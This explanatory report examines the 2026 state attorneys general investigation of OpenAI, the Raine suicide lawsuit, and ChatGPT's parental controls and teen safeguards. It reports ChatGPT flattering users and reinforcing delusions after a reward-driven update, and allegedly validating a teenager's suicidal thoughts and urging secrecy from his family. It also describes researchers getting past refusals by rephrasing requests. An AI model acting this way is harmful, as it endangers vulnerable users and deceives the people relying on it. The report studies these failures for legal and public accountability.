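# Minors, teenagers and seniors in the June 2026 multistate investigation of OpenAI

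## The investigation in brief, and how state attorneys general investigate

On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, on behalf of a coalition of state attorneys general. Press reports put their number at 42. Attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers and can investigate and sue companies under state law. The coalition wanted documents on many subjects, including how OpenAI treats users who are minors (under 18) or seniors. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that the investigation was still open in mid-October. As of early December, no finding, settlement or closure has become public. At least ten states have separately sued OpenAI: Florida on 1 June, eight states on 14 October and Oregon on 17 November.

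A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, not an accusation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* described this one as an information-gathering step. Nobody has published its text. Reuters's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) attributed the list of subjects to a person who would not be named. OpenAI confirmed some of them the next day, naming user data, the safety of minors and advertising, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cited the New York Times. The item on seniors comes only from the unnamed source.

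### How states investigate together

Every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general to enforce consumer protection law, alone or in a coalition, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* explains. A multistate investigation starts when two or more attorneys general decide to investigate the same company together. *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, summarises a December 2022 conference session in which the attorneys general of Illinois and Tennessee and two senior staff members described how this works. States join to share staff and expertise, which lets them take on cases that one office could not manage. Participation is voluntary, and each state remains sovereign, answers to its own residents and can leave at any time. The National Association of Attorneys General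 (NAAG) handles administration and has no say in whom the states investigate or how they resolve a case.

In practice, a few states direct most of a multistate investigation. Some groups have an executive committee, and attorneys general on another panel, described on Mondaq, worried that these committees sometimes divide settlement money unfairly among the other members. One lead state usually serves the subpoena for the group. New York did so in this investigation, and the New York Times named Colorado as another leader.

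The lead state needs its own legal power to do this. New York's main consumer protection statute, section 349 of its General Business Law, lets the attorney general take evidence, determine the facts and issue subpoenas before any lawsuit, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*. The statute is the obvious basis for the June subpoena, though James may have relied on other provisions too.

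The material a company must produce varies by state. According to NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), most attorneys general can use investigative subpoenas, which many states call civil investigative demands, and many can require documents, written answers to questions, and sworn statements. An attorney general can therefore read a company's internal files before deciding whether there is a case. A private plaintiff generally has to file a lawsuit before getting similar material.

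The two sides negotiate confidentiality, often at length, before the states receive any documents. The 2022 panellists said multistate investigations tend to be very slow because of those talks, the volume of documents, differences between state laws, disagreements among the states, and what they saw as delaying tactics by defence lawyers. Outsiders hear nothing for long periods, so six months without visible results is weak evidence of anything. The states had made no public announcement when news of the OpenAI subpoena broke, and the company declined to identify the states involved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026).

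The states may drop the investigation if they find too little, or they may settle. They can settle without first filing a complaint in court, according to NAAG's guide to consumer protection. If they have already sued, the settlement takes the form of a consent judgment. Settlements are common. In the period before 2021, NAAG counted 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year. After the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which affected nearly 150 million people, fifty attorneys general obtained a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states and changes to the company's security practices nationwide. The largest settlement, with the tobacco industry in 1998, brought 46 states more than $200 billion and barred the companies from marketing to young people. A restriction of that kind may matter more than the money in a case about teenagers and a chatbot.

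The states may instead go to court, together or separately. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, claiming it had designed its products to be addictive to children. That litigation led to a settlement worth up to $18 billion. New Mexico sued Meta separately and won $375 million in civil penalties from a jury, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. States in a joint investigation can also sue before it ends. OpenAI has not named the coalition's members, so it is unclear how many of the ten states now in court also belong to it.

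### What the states would have to prove

Most of these cases rest on state statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices. The wording varies by state, but the two basic claims, unfairness and deception, are similar.

To argue deception, a state compares what a company told the public with what was true. Oregon, for example, alleges in its suit that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing that it lacked the guardrails to protect them, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Such a case is largely about the company's own words in its safety pages, advertising and statements to parents. Internal documents are valuable because they can show what staff knew when the company made those statements.

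A state can bring an unfairness claim without showing that a company said anything false. In New York a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A state arguing that a chatbot's replies were making teenagers' eating disorders worse would have to show that the harm was serious and at least likely. OpenAI could respond that families could have avoided the harm, or that the product's usefulness to everyone else outweighs it. The first argument may succeed if a parent could have switched on a control that worked, so the quality of a company's parental controls becomes a legal question as well as a technical one. For the second, OpenAI could point to ChatGPT's many satisfied users, though a state could reply that a safer version would keep most of the benefit.

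New York also has a newer category, the "abusive" practice, which covers taking unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding of a product's material risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on somebody to act in their interests. This provision does not mention age, but the inability to protect one's own interests could easily describe a thirteen-year-old or an older person with failing memory. Reasonable reliance could describe anyone who has come to treat a chatbot as a confidant. A court might not read the provision this way.

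New York's section 349 covered only deceptive practices for nearly fifty years. On 19 December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to add unfair and abusive practices, and it took effect on 17 February 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Much of the conduct that troubles the states happened in 2024 and 2025. Unless a court applied the amendment retroactively, New York would probably have to treat that earlier conduct as deception or use a different statute. Other states may not have this problem, which is one practical reason to investigate as a group.

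The state can do all this without finding a particular person whom the company injured. Under New York's Section 349, the attorney general sues in the name of the people of the state, and for an unfairness claim a likely injury is enough. A private citizen suing under the same section must have suffered an injury, can sue only over deception, and recovers actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, with limited increases for wilful violations. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to his suit, which grew out of incidents elsewhere in the country.

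The difference also affects the strength of OpenAI's likely defence. Platformer's article predicted that OpenAI would argue, as Meta did, that the people who came to harm were in crisis long before they opened the app. That is a serious answer to a claim that ChatGPT caused a death, but a much weaker one to a claim that OpenAI misled parents about safety, because a statement can be misleading whether or not anybody dies. Injury still matters in a state case because it affects the size of the penalty and can sway judges and juries.

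A company's one complete defence under section 349 is that its conduct complies with the rules and statutes that the Federal Trade Commission or another federal agency administers. Before suing, the attorney general must normally notify the company by certified mail and allow five business days for a written reply.

### How penalties add up, and where age comes in

The maximum penalties are small per violation but can add up to large totals, depending on how a court counts violations. New York's maximum is $5,000 per violation, according to New York State Senate's *Section 350-D Civil penalty* (2023), and California's is $2,500, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*. Suppose OpenAI made one misleading safety claim and 10,000 parents in New York read it. A court could impose at most $5,000 if it treated the claim as a single violation, but up to $50 million if it counted one violation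 per parent. A judge can go far below the maximum, but a company with a very large user base still has a strong reason to avoid a ruling on how to count violations.

Both states have extra penalties for conduct that harms people aged 65 or older. In New York a court may add up to $10,000, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-C*. It must consider whether the company knew it was directing its conduct at elderly people or wilfully disregarded their rights, and what they lost. Many of the losses listed involve money or property, such as a home, a pension or retirement savings, which suggests that the drafters had swindlers in mind. But the list also covers people who were substantially more vulnerable because of age, poor health or impaired understanding and who "actually suffered physical, emotional, or economic damage", which could include emotional harm from a chatbot.

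California's supplement is up to $2,500 for each violation against a person who is 65 or older or disabled, according to FindLaw's text of the provision as of January 2025. It is added to the basic penalty and can double the total. New York's supplement does not include the words "for each violation", so it is less clear that it applies to each one separately. California also has a provision for tripling fines and penalties in cases brought for the benefit of seniors or disabled people, which appears in the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws*.

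These sections have no equivalent for minors, which is odd given that the states' lawsuits against OpenAI concentrate on teenagers. Youth can still matter to the basic claim, since a child may be less able to avoid an injury or understand a risk. Other laws also protect children, such as the federal rule requiring a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. But the New York and California consumer statutes explicitly provide extra penalties for harm to older people, which may be part of the reason the coalition asked about seniors. The states have not explained the request, and they may simply regard both groups as vulnerable.

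### ChatGPT's age rule, engagement and sycophancy

OpenAI allows minors to use ChatGPT from the age of 13 if a parent or guardian consents. Oregon alleges in its complaint that the company often fails to confirm that consent. If that is right, the rule does little to help OpenAI in court and may even help the state, since a parent could take the rule to mean that someone checks.

Two of the less familiar subjects in the reported list concern how the product behaves in use. One is engagement, which means how often and how long people use a product, and what the maker does to increase both. The states are worried about methods that work best on people who are lonely, young or unwell, though wanting customers to come back is ordinary business. When it announced the Oregon suit, the state's justice department alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to feel human in a way that hooks children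 into emotional dependence (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). OpenAI points to its safeguards, which include reminders to take a break.

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them at the cost of accuracy or safety. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, described it as a chatbot telling you "what you want to hear". Developers train chatbots partly on users' reactions, and people often like being agreed with, so training can unintentionally push a model towards agreement even when the user is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed harmful and delusional statements by users, and withdrew it four days later. OpenAI blamed a training signal based on user approval, which had weakened other controls, according to *OpenAI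 and the Multistate AG Investigation* in The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter.

The theory behind the October lawsuits combines the two ideas. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. An agreeable manner is not illegal by itself, so the states will need to connect it either to an injury that was likely and hard to avoid or to something untrue that OpenAI told the public. They would naturally look for that connection in records of how the company weighed user approval against accuracy and what it knew about the effects on younger and older users.

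## The first deaths, lawsuits and state warnings, April to October 2025

OpenAI has published part of that record itself, in two accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the fault arose and why OpenAI released the update although some of its testers had doubts.

### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

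OpenAI builds a chatbot by taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

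The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A model trained on people's ratings can learn to exploit quirks in its raters instead of giving better answers, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

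The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, which worried OpenAI more.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked fine, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. A few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

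The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm. OpenAI also checked the model's answers to questions about suicide and health, but a chatbot can pass those checks and still agree too readily with an unhappy person over several weeks.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In May it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of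 its safety work.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days and was unusually open about its mistake, which helps its case. But it also wrote in May 2025 that an over-agreeable chatbot raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, so it would struggle to argue that it learned of those risks any later. The states may want to know how much earlier it learned of them, and the internal discussions that OpenAI mentioned would be an obvious place to look.

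### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The faulty update came two weeks later, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents make the broader claim that GPT-4o was dangerous from its launch in May 2024.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed their *Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users. They make both arguments under strict product liability and under negligence; only negligence requires them to prove carelessness. They also sue for wrongful death, bring the claims Adam could have brought, and invoke California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general can also enforce.

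The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, is the fullest public version of their case. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was confiding in it about anxiety, and then about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that its replies validated those thoughts and drew him away from the people close to him. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the version of him that he let people see, while it had seen everything. His parents also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family find out, gave him information about methods and helped him plan his death.

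According to the complaint, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. His parents say OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped the conversations. They argue that the company could have done so, since it already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported.

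The Raines' most important allegation for the states concerns OpenAI's written rules for the model. They say that in 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They allege that on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI replaced that requirement with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The model was still not to encourage or enable self-harm, and the Raines call these instructions contradictory. They also allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model instead to take extra care in risky situations.

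They believe that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking, and point out that Adam's use rose sharply after the second one. The timing fits, but a teenager whose crisis was getting worse might have written more messages under any rules. OpenAI gives a different history, saying that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with empathy. That would mean it had moved away from flat refusals more than a year before GPT-4o. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company's written rules may change before or after its training does. It is also unclear whether a refusal is the safer reply, because a teenager who gets one may turn to a parent or may decide that nobody will listen. Drafts and emails from the time could show which of these considerations OpenAI had in mind.

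The family's lawyers have also said they will prove that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They allege that employees cut safety testing short and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. They have not yet been able to name those employees.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it.

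The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the family's lawyer called the response disturbing.

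The argument about Adam's history is the stronger of the two because, if he was already at serious risk, his parents will find it hard to prove that he would have lived had ChatGPT answered differently. The misuse argument looks weaker, at least for a teenager. A suicidal 16-year-old is unlikely to read the terms of use, and OpenAI had trained its model to respond to people in his situation, so it plainly foresaw that they would use ChatGPT.

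More than 100 referrals would be good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they do not settle the case, because the Raines are complaining about the other replies. A jury might even wonder why a system that had detected the danger 100 times did nothing stronger than refer him again.

Most outsiders cannot yet judge which side describes the chats more fairly. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest.

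### Where the case stands

Besides the Raines' case, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in November 2025 from plaintiffs who claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers for those plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle all eight cases. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit.

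Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026, when there were twelve cases. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also put all of them on hold until a trial judge took over. The two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over documents already requested, but neither could file motions about them or challenge the other's pleadings. The order made OpenAI's pending motion for a pause unnecessary. The Raines, who had sued first, now had to wait for the other cases.

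Teenagers are a minority in these cases. Five of the first eight lawsuits concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. These ages suggest that the danger does not end at 18, although eight lawsuits cannot show which age group is most at risk.

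The Judicial Council of California later ordered the cases to be coordinated and heard in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published on 27 February 2026, said the company expected a number of new cases. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in the same court, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December 2026 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The central question in the Raines' case therefore appears to be open more than a year after they sued.

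### Why long conversations are a problem

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an article about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. The article did not name Adam, but mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases". In it, OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, which has come up in the argument about ChatGPT and teenagers ever since.

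OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" during long conversations. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company did not explain the cause or say how often this happens. One plausible reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as on its training, so a long and intimate exchange can strongly influence it to continue in the same way.

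The pattern could reconcile the two sides' accounts of the Raine chats, because ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help more than 100 times and still given him dangerous replies later. OpenAI has not said that this happened.

The weakness is particularly bad for a distressed teenager. The safeguards work best for somebody who asks one worrying question and leaves, and worst for a lonely person who comes back every night and treats the chatbot as a friend. That person is also the most likely to have stopped talking to anybody else. A parent who tried ChatGPT for ten minutes would see sensible answers and a helpline number, and could reasonably conclude that it was safe.

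OpenAI admitted two other faults in the same article. Its classifiers, the programs that check replies and block harmful ones, sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through material they should have blocked. OpenAI had also set a single standard of ideal behaviour for users of every age, and later added extra protections for those it knew to be under 18. A week after the article, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

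In October 2025, OpenAI said that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The Decoder reported that replies about suicide met the standard 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent, and that the new model was more than 95 per cent reliable in long and difficult conversations.

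These are large gains, but small failure rates add up over a long conversation. If each reply at a dangerous moment independently has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in 20 is about 64 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, since OpenAI chose hard cases for its tests, or higher, since one bad reply may make the next more likely. In a later post about GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported a further 39 per cent improvement in suicide and self-harm cases, but said that recognising a risk that emerges only over time was still a difficult, long-term challenge.

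### A test with simulated 13-year-olds

Several weeks before the Raines sued, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to measure what ChatGPT tells vulnerable teenagers. Its study, *Fake Friend* (2025), had two parts.

In the first part, researchers opened free accounts for three invented 13-year-olds in the United States. One was depressed, one was preoccupied with losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Through each account, the researchers asked GPT-4o 20 prepared questions over up to two hours, and they followed up some of the chatbot's own suggestions. All three accounts received harmful advice, two of them within two minutes of registering. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by making a simple change to how they presented the request.

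Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to their story on PBS, ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans anyway. This gives some independent support to the group's account. In the version of the story carried by Global News, OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot identifies and responds to sensitive situations.

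In the second part of the study, the researchers sent each of the 60 questions 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software developers use the model directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53 per cent) harmful. Of those 638, 297 also suggested a way to continue, such as a customised plan. The 53 per cent figure is the study's best-known number, but it is easy to misread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) features it prominently.

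The researchers wrote the questions to probe for danger, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT gives teenagers harmful answers half the time. The 1,200 replies came through the API, not from the three teenage accounts. Those accounts had registered an age of 13, and OpenAI says it applies stronger protections to minors, so the API figure may overstate what a known 13-year-old would have received. The group's own staff decided which replies counted as harmful, and 20 answers to the same question are less informative than answers to 20 different ones. The study may also understate the risk after months of conversation, because it sent the questions separately and OpenAI itself says its safeguards are weaker in long conversations.

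The group went beyond its evidence when it called the failures "deliberately designed features", because testing a model's outputs can show that it gives bad advice but not what its designers intended.

The first part of the study is better supported. Three accounts are enough to show that a user registered as 13 could get dangerous advice within minutes. The researchers also found that ChatGPT did not check the user's age or ask for evidence of parental consent, and Oregon would allege much the same in court more than a year later.

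### The August letter from 44 attorneys general

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines filed their suit, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies about chatbots and children. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several makers of companion apps. Two Republicans, from Tennessee and South Carolina, and two Democrats, from Illinois and North Carolina, led the group. New York, whose attorney general would serve the subpoena ten months later, also signed, as did California, Delaware and Florida, but Oregon did not.

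The attorneys general relied chiefly on internal documents from Meta, and OpenAI was not their main target. Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt and act out romances with children as young as eight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025). The attorneys general also cited cases in which other companies' chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers towards suicide and murder. But they wrote mainly about sexual conversation, and they demanded guardrails against sexualising children. They did not yet mention sycophancy or the failure of safeguards in long conversations, and the letter is weak evidence of anything OpenAI had done.

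According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, they argued that the same conduct would be unlawful or even criminal if a human engaged in it. The comparison is persuasive for an adult who sends sexual messages to a child, but it is harder to apply to a company whose software produces a reply that no employee wrote or read. This may be why the Meta documents, which showed that people had approved the behaviour in advance, mattered so much to them.

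The attorneys general also admitted that government had been too slow to address the harm social media did to children and said they would not repeat the mistake. They closed by warning, "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (Louisiana Attorney General, *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*).

The letter of 25 August 2025 proposed no specific enforcement, as the National Association of Attorneys General noted, and it created no new duties. But it put the companies on notice, so OpenAI could not easily say afterwards that it was unaware of the states' concern about children.

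### California, Delaware and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general supervise charities as well as enforcing consumer law, which gave two of the signatories, California and Delaware, a second source of power over OpenAI. The nonprofit that governed the company and its profit-making subsidiaries was a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025, both states had a chance to ask for changes.

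On 5 September, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about the death of a young Californian and the killing of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut by her son, who had been using ChatGPT. They said the company's safeguards had not worked, asked what it was doing about safety and reminded the board that they were still reviewing its plans. Unlike the August letter, this one was only about OpenAI and dealt with people who had died.

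Six days later, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions, how they limit the effects on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. It used its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry did not protect OpenAI from the states, because a request for information creates no federal rules that the company could claim to have followed.

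OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bonta and Jennings had agreed not to oppose it after the company made commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's continuing control. They obtained those commitments less than two months after their letter, without filing a lawsuit or proving that ChatGPT had caused a death. The other attorneys general had no role in approving the restructuring and would have to rely on consumer protection law.

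## Parental controls and rules for teenage users, September to December 2025

OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued. It had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls while both states were still reviewing its restructuring. A parent or guardian could connect their own account to a teenager's, change some of the teenager's settings and receive a warning if the teenager seemed to be in danger.

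### Linking the accounts

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept it. A later OpenAI help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, adds that each teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so if the parents live apart, only one of them gets the warnings. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who then loses control of the settings and receives no further warnings.

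At launch, parents could set quiet hours when ChatGPT would not work, and could turn off voice conversations, image generation and memory. A parent worried about a child growing too attached to the chatbot might start with memory, since OpenAI had found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI could train its models on a teenager's conversations unless a parent opted out.

Linking accounts also turned on extra content restrictions. OpenAI said these would reduce graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only a parent could turn the restrictions off.

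Parents can block a teenager's access to ChatGPT at set times, but they cannot read the teenager's conversations or monitor their activity. OpenAI's support staff will not give parents transcripts either.

### From a warning sign to an alert

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm. When it finds some, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. When the controls launched, the company was still deciding when to call the police or another emergency service, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

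According to the OpenAI help page, the alert briefly describes the type of concern and may point to sources of support, but it includes none of the conversation. OpenAI also warns there that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not start working until a few hours after the accounts are linked. The launch announcement gave no target for how quickly reviewers would act.

Self-harm was the only reason for an alert that OpenAI described in September 2025. On 13 July 2026, an update to the launch announcement extended alerts to cases where OpenAI bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The same update appears on the Swedish version, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). The current help page also covers signs of disordered eating.

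### How many users show signs of distress

On 27 October, four weeks after the launch, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. It also reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer poor replies, depending on the type of distress. The table adds approximate numbers of people, based on the 700 million weekly users reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI imposes age gates as teen AI use surges*.

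| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in poor replies in everyday use | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 80% | 42% |

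Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. OpenAI called these figures initial estimates and said they could change materially, because such conversations are rare and small differences in method have a large effect on the result.

The improvement figures measure how often the model's replies fell short of OpenAI's own written guide to good and bad answers, not whether anybody felt better, called a helpline or came to less harm. For everyday use, OpenAI compared the GPT-5 of 15 August with the new version, deployed on 3 October according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The clinicians instead compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, judging more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They agreed with one another about 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the size of the gain depends partly on which clinicians'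 judgements are used.

The largest improvement was in OpenAI's automated tests, where the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems rose from 27 to 92 per cent. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the earlier share would have been higher in ordinary use. But the August model, which scored 27 per cent, had been ChatGPT's default for weeks, and the states may want to know when OpenAI first saw that score.

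The states cannot work out from these figures how many minors are in danger. OpenAI did not break the figures down by age, and probably could not have done so reliably, because it relied largely on the ages users gave and was still building its age prediction software. If 2 per cent of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a week were minors, there would be about 21,000 of them, and if 10 per cent were, about 105,000. The published estimate is compatible with both. Applying the 0.15 per cent rate to the number of teenage users would be no better, since teenagers may be more or less likely than adults to be suicidal or to tell a chatbot about it.

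The estimates help explain why OpenAI had people review the software's warnings before alerting parents. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning in a week. A program that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce 1,350 correct warnings and nearly 10,000 false ones, so without human review about seven in every eight alerts to parents would be false.

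By the launch, OpenAI had begun moving sensitive conversations to models it considered better suited to them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* recounted a Reddit user's complaint about a small error of this kind. He had told ChatGPT that a storm had knocked over his plant, and it told him to breathe and assured him that he was safe.

### The rules for users under 18

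On 6 November, OpenAI released a Teen Safety Blueprint, which it hoped lawmakers would use when drafting standards for teenagers' use of AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). At the time, senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors altogether.

The more detailed commitments came on 18 December, when the company added a set of under-18 principles to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the published document that describes how the company intends its models to behave. The general rules continued to apply to everybody, and the new principles explained how to apply them to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) listed four commitments:

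- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- encourage relationships and support away from the screen;
- treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults;
- be transparent about what to expect.

ChatGPT was to take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, body image, disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The last of these is close to the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family find out. If a teenager was in immediate danger, ChatGPT was to urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

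Suppose a 30-year-old and a 15-year-old each ask ChatGPT to play their girlfriend and say how much she missed them today. For adults, OpenAI tells its models to balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy, according to its later comparison, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. The restriction on romantic roleplay applies to teenagers, so ChatGPT could probably play along with the adult if the scene stayed within its general rules. It should still notice if the adult seemed to be giving up real relationships for the chatbot, because the October training on emotional reliance was not limited to teenagers.

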